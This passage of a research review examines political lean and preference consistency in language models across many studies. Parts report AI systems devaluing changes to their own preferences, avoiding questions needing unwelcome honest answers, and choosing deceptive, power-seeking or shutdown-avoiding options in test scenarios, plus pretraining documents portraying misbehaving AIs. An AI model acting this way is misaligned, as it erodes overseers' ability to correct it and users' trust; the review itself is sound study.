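Reward models give every text a numerical score, so neutral answers are not an issue. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic, and compared the scores that reward models gave to each side. Three publicly available reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was wider in the larger ones. The models' developers had used different data and methods, though, so size may not explain the wider gap.

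The second experiment controlled for this better. The researchers trained Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters as reward models on four sets of true and false statements. The models were meant to reward only truth. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model favoured left-leaning statements, and the gap usually grew with model size.

Political content in the truthfulness data does not explain this, because Fulay and colleagues found very little and removed it. To test whether writing style could produce the same pattern, they also trained a simple model that only counts short word sequences. It reproduced the pattern on only one of the four datasets. The remaining possibility is that the base models learned to link truth with left-leaning statements during pretraining.

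The three Pythia sizes went through the same training, so they give a cleaner size comparison than the Wahl-O-Mat studies. But their results are average rewards in arbitrary units. A larger reward model might simply spread its scores more widely on every subject, which would also widen the political gap. The direction also varied by topic, and the truth-trained models favoured the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty.

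### Results that do not fit the trend

Röttger and colleagues did not test whether model size affects Political Compass scores, although two later papers cite them for conflicting findings on this. They calculated scores for only two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They also included three sizes of Llama 2, but only to measure how often models gave a valid answer. Without pressure to choose, the 7B version did so for 6.5% of the propositions and the 13B version for 45.2%. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites them in a footnote for the claim that earlier work had not found size to be a determining factor. Gurgurov and colleagues cite them as agreeing that larger models lean further left.

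Kamal and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.2 1B to see whether prompts and fine-tuning affect a smaller model's scores in similar ways, and found that the effects were mostly similar. They did not test which model leans further left.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned four chat models on eight datasets, half of them political. Both kinds of dataset often shifted the compass scores significantly. So if a developer trains the large and small versions of a model on different examples, their scores could differ for reasons unrelated to size, even if none of the examples is political.

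*Only a Little to the Left* provides evidence against a general size effect. It used 89 statements, 30 prompt versions and mostly free-text answers, and included a reversed version of every statement. The chat versions of Llama 2 at 7B and 13B scored close together, as did Falcon at 7B and 40B. The Llama models differ in size by less than a factor of two, so a small effect would be easy to miss. The Falcon result is stronger evidence because those models differ by almost a factor of six. GPT-4 was also closer to the centre than GPT-3.5.

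The trend can reverse in a different task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles and measured the leaning of the summaries they wrote. In Gemma 3, a family that moves left with size on the Political Compass, the smallest model's summaries were fairly balanced and those of the larger models leaned further right. In Qwen 2.5, the smaller models' summaries leaned left, while those of the largest moved towards the centre-right. These results are compatible with the questionnaire results because a summary depends on which articles' points a model keeps, but a larger model's questionnaire score would be a poor guide to how it summarises the news.

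### What is known about base models

A study could separate the explanations if it met the requirements for a sound comparison and counted left, right and neutral answers for each model size. If only decisiveness changes with size, the left share of the decided answers will stay the same. If random answers are the cause, the left share will rise overall but not on the statements that models of both sizes answer consistently. A rise on those statements would be evidence that larger models do lean further left.

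None of these studies reports such counts for base models. *Only a Little to the Left* comes closest, labelling answers from the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The 7B model leaned moderately left when prompted for its opinion and strongly right when prompted to "please respond", so it hardly had a stable leaning to compare with the 13B model's.

Older work on models without chat training does little to answer this question. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that different sizes of ALBERT and BART, two early families of language models, could differ noticeably in political leaning. It suggested that larger models might pick up subtler biases from their data, but did not test this.

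A more recent comparison suggests that size alone does not produce the lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three base models on a scale built from US election surveys. Two of them, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, were near the political centre and gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. The instruction-tuned versions of both were close to strong Democrats. The two models come from different families, and a near-even mix could again mean random answers. Still, Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear lean to the left until its developer trained it further.

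## Do preferences become more consistent and more alike as models grow?

A political questionnaire has a few dozen propositions, too few to show whether a model's choices are consistent across a wider range of subjects. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between hundreds of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models chose more consistently and ranked the events more alike, and the researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. That conclusion goes well beyond the finding that choices are consistent, because it implies that the same preferences also guide what a model does when it isn't asked about them.

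### From paired choices to a utility scale

The study used 500 short descriptions of events. Each prompt showed the model two of them, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and recorded how often the model chose each event. They tested only a sample of the 124,750 possible pairs, starting with random pairs and then repeatedly adding pairs that looked closely matched and whose events had appeared in few comparisons.

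They turned these choices into a scale with a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that treats each event's utility (how strongly the language model favours it) as a random draw from a bell curve. Event x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever event has the higher draw:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Suppose x has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while y has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 1.0, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is also 1.0, so the model picks x with probability Φ(1), about 84%. If both standard deviations were half as large, the probability would be Φ(2), about 98%. Two models can therefore have the same average ranking but differ a lot in how reliably they follow it.

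The researchers fitted these values to some of the comparisons and used them to predict the rest. Good predictions mean that one scale describes most of the model's choices.

### What changed with capability

More capable models were more decisive, and their choices depended less on the order of the options. The fitted utilities also predicted their choices better. Preference cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest models.

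Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three events and picks the higher-ranked one in each pair with probability p. The chance of a cycle is then p × (1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9 and just under 1% when p is 0.99. Picking at random gives 25%. With a cycle rate of 1%, the largest models evidently follow some ranking closely, but the small ones could have much the same ranking and follow it unreliably.

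Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more alike as capability rose, which they think comes largely from overlapping pretraining data. But random error makes any two lists of utilities look less alike. If two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9 and only 60% of the variation in each measured list is real, the measured correlation will be about 0.54. If 95% is real, it will be about 0.86. Some of the convergence could therefore be better measurement of a similarity that was already there.

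Many of the plots use scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, instead of parameter counts, so they mix the effects of size and post-training. Models also answer MMLU by picking a letter, as they do in the preference questions, so a model that is bad at matching letters to options will do poorly on MMLU and look indecisive on the preference questions.

The study tested only chat models, not base models. The main text mentions 23 models, 18 of them open, while the appendix lists 33. The results therefore can't show whether the orderliness comes from pretraining or from later training, though one result suggests that later training matters. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 preference questions, its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If developers train their chat models towards similar answers, that alone could make the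 models converge.

Mazeika and colleagues take the unusual view that a model that always picks A, or always picks B, whatever the order of the options, is expressing indifference between them. Their evidence is that the utilities fit better after they average the two orders, which turns such cases into 50:50 choices. However, averaging would also improve the fit if the model simply had a habit of picking A, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

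### What the models preferred

To study political preferences, the researchers used 150 US policy proposals. They had Llama 3.3 70B imitate more than 30 politicians and party averages, then plotted the resulting utilities alongside those of the language models. The main axis of difference ran from left to right, and the language models clustered tightly, consistent with the left lean found on questionnaires. The plot doesn't test whether size affected the models' positions.

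The results on power are more reassuring than the paper's general tone. The researchers scored each event by how much power it would give an AI, and correlated the scores with the models' utilities. More capable models were strongly averse to coercive power, which relies on physical force, with a few exceptions. Their utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power, and this correlation neither rose nor fell with capability. If larger models had only become less random, it should have risen. Either the underlying preference weakened as the noise fell, or the utilities contained little noise to begin with. In the second case, noise would also be a weaker explanation for the convergence.

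Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models value changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of events with different utilities and added, for each pair, a future in which the model's preference between the two has flipped. More capable models gave lower utilities to the flips that reversed the largest gaps in utility. The researchers call this a fall in corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to one's values, but say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

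Another, more ordinary explanation is that some of these futures sound bad even to someone who doesn't care about keeping their own values. The 500 events include a devastating asteroid impact and receiving a kayak, and a future in which an AI prefers the impact to the kayak sounds bad to anyone who thinks asteroid impacts are bad. Larger gaps produce more alarming futures of this kind, so a model that understands the descriptions better should rate them lower. A fairer test would use flips that are harmless to everyone else, such as a change in taste from kayaks to parrots.

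### Improving one option

A utility scale can fit a fixed list of choices well and still fail on slightly different ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with events from the original list. The researchers wrote six variants of each event, three with less and three with more of whatever made it worth choosing. Each event and its variants formed a seven-step "ladder", and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed their checks. Models chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a better version of an event at least as often as a worse one.

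When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they recognised the better version 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared the steps with outside statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences were free of reversals. A sequence counts as free of reversals only if all six changes from one step to the next go the right way. If those changes were independent, a success rate of about 92% on each would produce the 59.5% figure, so individual reversals would be much rarer than that figure suggests.

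The comparison within the GPT-5.4 family bears directly on scale:

| Version | No reversals, reasoning off | No reversals, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three versions were more consistent when given time to reason, but the largest was less consistent than Mini in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) may make the small model more consistent than the larger one. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0%.

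In the study's one comparison with a base model, post-training probably made the choices more decisive, but it is much less clear that it made them more sensible. Only 10.1% of sequences from the base version of GLM-4.5 had no reversals, against 79.5% for the post-trained version with reasoning off. But a completely flat sequence also passes this test, so a model that always picks the same statement, however much the event improves, gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score at 80.1% with reasoning on, did produce notably flat curves. The researchers scored the base model by its probabilities, which can produce many small dips. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two GLM versions scored about the same, at 0.964 for the base version and 0.957 for the post-trained one.

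### The same choice in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when they asked in seven different languages, relabelled the options, or put long software logs before the question. But the logs were unrelated to the choice, whereas people usually ask for a judgement as part of some task.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, both with no stated context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They asked about every pair ten times in each order, in all five settings, for 122,500 choices per model. The models could reason briefly before answering.

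The broad order of outcomes was very stable across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and receiving money stayed above owing it. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were larger in subjective areas such as animal welfare and human life than in world events like nuclear war. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. A measurement of how much a model objects to changes in itself could therefore vary considerably with the task.

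Changing the context moved the average outcome about as far in Claude's ranking (2.6 places) as in Llama 3.1 8B's (2.7). Claude had the most significant changes of any model and Llama the fewest, but this may be because Claude's answers vary less within each context, which makes its shifts easier to detect. The difference in counts therefore may not show that capability makes preferences less stable.

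Exchange rates changed more than rankings did. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated these rates by fitting a curve to the utility of different quantities of each good, U(N) = a × ln N + b, and working out how many units of one good had the same utility as a given quantity of another. They found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, small changes in utility can change these rates a lot. If two goods have the same a, a utility gap of only 2.3 × a gives an exchange rate of ten to one, and half that gap gives about three to one.

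Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler rate, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. These ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so the rate between human life and large sums of money is more reliable. It still varied by a factor of 1.89.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were more consistent about which option is better than about how much better it is. The study asked six models to estimate what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It then compared the difference between two estimated prices with the models' direct estimate of the price change that would make the two offers equally good. Depending on the model, the two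 figures disagreed significantly in 42–88% of comparisons, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2–13%. The models were estimating a customer's preferences rather than reporting their own, but the results still show that a sensible ranking is weak evidence for the exact amounts behind it.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether context changes the model's preferences or only what it infers the user wants. In a school essay, for example, the model may write what such essays usually say while its own preference stays the same. But asking the question plainly is also a context, and only the Reddit context produced rankings that differed more from the rest. There is no obvious reason, then, to treat the plain question's rankings as the model's real values.

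### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model has goals, it should presumably do better work when good work leads to an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven instruction-tuned models. They first fitted each model's utilities for saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving various animals, and enacting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

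The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes.

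The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to make sure that the judges could detect a difference in quality at all:

| First prompt, compared with second | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, compared with dispreferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
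| Strong appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote better essays when asked to make an effort, which shows that they had room to improve and that the judges could detect the improvement. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the essays, which were no better when the models could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. The result was also null when the models could reason before writing.

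I think this is the strongest evidence against the idea that the fitted utilities are goals, but a language model has little reason to believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 people because of a translation. The harmful-cause result complicates this, because an equally fictional consequence did make the work worse. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that post-training had probably taught the models to oppose, so that result may reflect a learned reaction to harmful requests.

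### Choices the model has to carry out

The best reply on behalf of Mazeika and colleagues is that effort is a poor test of a model's preferences. People don't necessarily write better essays when a sponsor supports their favourite charity, but that doesn't mean they have no values. A model's preferences may show up instead in which tasks it picks, what it recommends and what it refuses.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable. Twenty models chose between pairs of tasks and had to start on the one they chose. When the tasks were Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A (a correlation of −0.67 with capability), and stronger preferences (0.51). The models also avoided questions where an honest answer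 would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 Elo points, which means they would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one about 14% of the time.

Models also avoided tedious work. When offered a shorter or longer version of the same job, they chose the shorter one more often for tasks such as converting Roman numerals than for writing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues consider the preference emergent, pointing out that developers have every reason to train models to do dull work. But the study tested no base models, so it can't show where the preference came from.

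The trend in cycles is also less certain because some weaker models mostly chose whichever task was in a particular position, which by itself creates cycles. Without those models, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 for Quora questions, but for occupational tasks it was only −0.25 and no longer significant.

Other studies partly support the reply. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated preferences predict donation advice, refusals and task performance in five frontier models. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the preferences predicted advice and refusals, but the results for performance were mixed or null. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depends on who receives the donation, which is closer to an effect on effort. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions,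 such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

However, stated preferences do not reliably predict behaviour in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their play in the final round of several games, where no later moves could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) covers eight models in six kinds of scenario where earning the most points carried a penalty, such as shutdown. Raising the stakes had a statistically significant effect on choices in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment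 and Steering?*, inferred preferences from models' decisions under uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues describe the coherence they found as only moderate.

The reply refutes the view that stated preferences predict nothing. But recommending a charity, naming a painting and picking a task are all choices between options, much like the original questions, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it is working on an assigned task and has no choice to make.

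### Orderly choices, a shared direction or goals

The finding that holds up best is that models' stated choices become more consistent as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found this across a wide range of models, and Wang and colleagues found a similar trend with different questions and a different measure of capability. But the trend is with capability among post-trained models, and the GPT-5.4 results suggest that among recent models a larger version need not be more consistent than a smaller one.

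There is good evidence that models' preferences share a direction on broad comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' study, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for types of occupational work, where some pairs of models hardly agreed. A post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, describes the seven models' preferences as generally similar, including some that developers presumably never intended, such as valuing atheists and Muslims far above Christians. The next model can reasonably be expected to rank human lives above money, but its exchange rate between the lives of people from two countries is hard to predict.

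Preferences carry over to some advice, refusals and choices of task, but these utilities are not goals that drive behaviour in general. A developer therefore has good reason to worry if a model ranks one group's lives above another's and then advises on aid spending. But the same ranking gives little reason to expect the model to translate a document badly because a group it ranks lower would benefit.

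## What does pretraining contribute?

Mazeika and colleagues suspected that models' preferences grow alike largely because developers pretrain them on much the same text, but they couldn't check this. Researchers can test it by checking whether the pretraining text leans the same way as the model, by giving different base models the same post-training, or by changing the text and pretraining again. Changing the text gives the clearest evidence, but it is expensive, so the few experiments of this kind use fairly small models.

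### Political documents in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose these models because their pretraining corpora don't overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included both centrist and non-political text. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the researchers kept that label.

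| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction data | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
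| Preference data | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset leans left, and the post-training data lean furthest. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is higher in the instruction data than in the pretraining text because the instruction data contain almost no right-leaning documents. Their share of left-leaning documents is no larger. Typical keywords in the instruction data's political topics include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", so some of the documents counted as left-leaning are probably answers in which an assistant declines to generalise about a group of people. A model could learn to do that without learning anything about, for example, tax policy.

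The classifier's labels are imperfect, but the errors probably don't create the imbalance. On news articles that people had already rated, it correctly labeled 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may well understate the leftward lean. Among pretraining documents from 94 popular US news sites, 80–86% came from left-leaning sites, but 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were left-leaning, so the corpora roughly reproduce the mix of popular American news sites.

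Text in other languages can have a very different political make-up. State media outlets supply 17.8% of Uyghur web data and 7.8% of Belarusian web data, according to an audit in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

### What eight policy issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then tested whether the data and the models take the same sides. They used eight policy issues, including a larger welfare state, environmental protection and stricter migration rules. Another classifier labelled each document as supporting a policy, opposing it or neither, and each dataset received a score for each issue:

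stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported environmental protection and 313 opposed it, for a score of 0.54. On stricter migration rules, 459 documents were in favor and 533 against, for a score of −0.07. To score the models, the researchers largely reused the voting-advice statements and prompt variations from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*.

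The eight data scores and the eight model scores correlated at 0.88 on average across seven pairings of a model with a dataset. Five of those pairings are Olmo 3 at different stages of training, so they amount to far fewer than seven independent confirmations. For the Olmo 3 base model and its pretraining data, the correlation was 0.92 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.99). For Falcon2 it was 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98). For Pythia it was only 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93), and that interval includes zero. The researchers attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers, which is plausible for an older base model. Pythia also slightly favoured stricter migration rules, although its training documents leaned slightly against them.

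With eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A bigger problem is that the eight issues fall into two groups. Supporting four of the policies counts as left-wing, and supporting the other four counts as right-wing. Suppose that both the data and the model average +0.5 on the left-wing policies and −0.5 on the right-wing ones. Within each group, the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the data's variation has nothing to do with the model's. The correlation would still be about

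0.5² / (0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

A figure of 0.88 may therefore show little more than that the data and the models both lean left overall.

The corpora are also too similar to show which one a model learned from. The scores of Dolma 3 and the Pile correlate at 0.95. If Olmo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, it must correlate at 0.76 or higher with the Pile, even though its developers didn't train it on the Pile. Pythia, which did learn from the Pile, correlates with it at 0.66.

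This design can show that the text used before post-training leans left, and that Olmo 3's base model already takes broadly the same sides as its chat version. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that the text caused the model's stances. Olmo 3's midtraining data also included instructions, so even the base model's stances may not come from ordinary web text alone.

### The same preference data on different base models

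Giving different models identical later training is closer to an experiment, because any remaining difference must come from the models' starting points. Christian and colleagues, who found the reward models that favoured "Love" and "Freedom", did this on a larger scale.

They first gave ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma, 54 prompts. Half asked in various ways for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst, and each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared two sets of words from psychology: agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "family" and "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst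 thing ever, so the difference isn't just that one family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models favoured communion overall. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

The ten models had gone through different training, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They turned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B into reward models using the same comparisons and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Training on more comparisons led to a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after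 that many. A pair of reward models from another research group differed strongly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

The gap in the controlled runs must come from the starting models. These were instruction-tuned, so Meta's and Google's own post-training could have produced it. The researchers therefore also looked at the word probabilities of the purely pretrained versions and found the same pattern, which is good evidence that at least part of the gap arises in pretraining. The two companies used different text, filters and network designs, so this doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible.

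The difference also seems to grow with model size. For this test, the researchers compared chat versions of Llama 3 (1B to 70B) and Gemma 2 (2B to 27B) directly, without reward models. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

½ × (p + q) × ln(q / p)

A positive score means Llama favours the word more than Gemma does. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, and the gap widened as either model got larger, with one exception.

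The gap between larger models can be wider because they are more decisive, even if they don't disagree about more. Suppose a small Gemma gives "Love" 40% and "Freedom" 20%, while a small Llama does the reverse. The gap between the two words' scores is then 0.42. If the larger versions favour the same words but give them 80% and the other word 10%, the gap rises to 1.87. Still, on this question, chat models from different developers did not become more alike with size.

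### Swapping the instruction data

Both the base model and the instruction data could shape a chat model's biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the two influences with a method they call cross-tuning. They tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on both their own instruction datasets (Tulu 2 for OLMo, Flan for T5) and each other's, and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds. If the instruction data determine the biases, models tuned on Flan should resemble each other, whereas if the base model determines them, the OLMo models should.

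The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement seen in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between models.

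On average, models with different bases were 12% further apart than models with the same base, compared with 4% for instruction data. The base model therefore mattered more, but the models clustered only weakly by either factor. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scores 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Noise is part of the reason. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores of the researchers' OLMo and T5 models correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own tuned versions.

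Pretraining can determine the direction of a bias that appears only after instruction tuning. One example is belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one version of this test, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After instruction tuning by their developers, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. Comparing only the base and tuned versions of each model would have made the instruction data look like the source of both biases.

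The belief-bias result shows that a base model's neutral score doesn't rule out an influence from pretraining. This weakens the common argument that post-training created a chat model's political lean because the base model scores near the centre and the chat version scores further left. However, *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) does trace geopolitical bias to post-training.

Cross-tuning also has weaknesses. Whether the base model or the data appears to matter more depends on how much the chosen models and datasets differ. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, whereas Tulu 2 and Flan are both general-purpose collections. Two sets of partisan essays would presumably have had a larger effect. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, and this might overstate the base model's influence. They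 partly addressed this by testing versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned, and these again grouped by base model. None of their controlled runs included preference training.

### Changing the text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), an early study of changing the text, continued the pretraining of two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news sites and from Reddit. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the models generally moved towards the side of the text. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. Its social score changed by an average of 1.60 points with the Reddit collections and 0.64 with the news collections. For comparison, Röttger and colleagues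 moved GPT-3.5 by 2.5 points on this axis by changing one verb in the prompt. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to propaganda in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They first found that chatbots are more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Because this is only a correlation, they then gave an openly available model extra pretraining on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They report that the model then answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively.

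Extra pretraining shows that text can change a model's dispositions, but the added text comes last, when it may have an unusually strong effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how the text portrayed AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For others, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and research papers, in which AIs behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

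The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned (for example, the AI would deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down). They had built the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these scenarios, with thousands for each. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. After pretraining, every model went through the same instruction tuning and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option when told in the prompt that it was an AI. For the post-trained models, the prompt was "You are an AI assistant."

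| Pretraining text | Matched scenarios, base | Matched, post-trained | Unmatched scenarios, base | Unmatched, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Well-behaved AIs added in the last 1% | 1% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
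| Misbehaving AIs added in the last 1% | 74% | 48% | 68% | 43% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to the unmatched scenarios and mostly persisted after post-training. Removing the AI discussion also helped, so ordinary web text seems to contribute to the behaviour. The researchers changed the pretraining text and gave every model the same later training, so these results are more direct evidence of pretraining's effect than any of the correlations.

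The results for the model with misbehaving AIs throughout its training text are much harder to explain. As a base model, it did worse on the matched scenarios than the model trained on ordinary text (51% against 45%), but after identical post-training it did clearly better (27% against 41%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when such documents appeared only at the end, the model stayed worse than the ordinary-text model. The researchers had the budget for only one run per condition, and the ordinary-text model was an existing one that had seen its data in a different order, so chance may play a part. If the reversal is real, a base model that scores worse than another can still become the better chat model.

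The post-training also did little that would erase the differences. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not AIs that deceive or seek power, and it hardly changed the model trained on ordinary text. The finished Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on none of the special documents, chose the misaligned option in 14% of the matched scenarios, close to the 12% for the model given documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training. Olmo 3 had different pretraining and more post-training, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can get a low score without the special documents.

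The effect was also quite narrow. Fictional stories about kind AIs were much less effective than documents about situations like those in the test, and the synthetic documents barely changed the models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that political text shapes political answers. Left- and right-leaning documents together make up about 5–6% of the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled, several times the share of synthetic documents in Tice's experiment. But real political text argues for both sides, and it rarely matches the wording of a questionnaire so closely.

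### When later training points the other way

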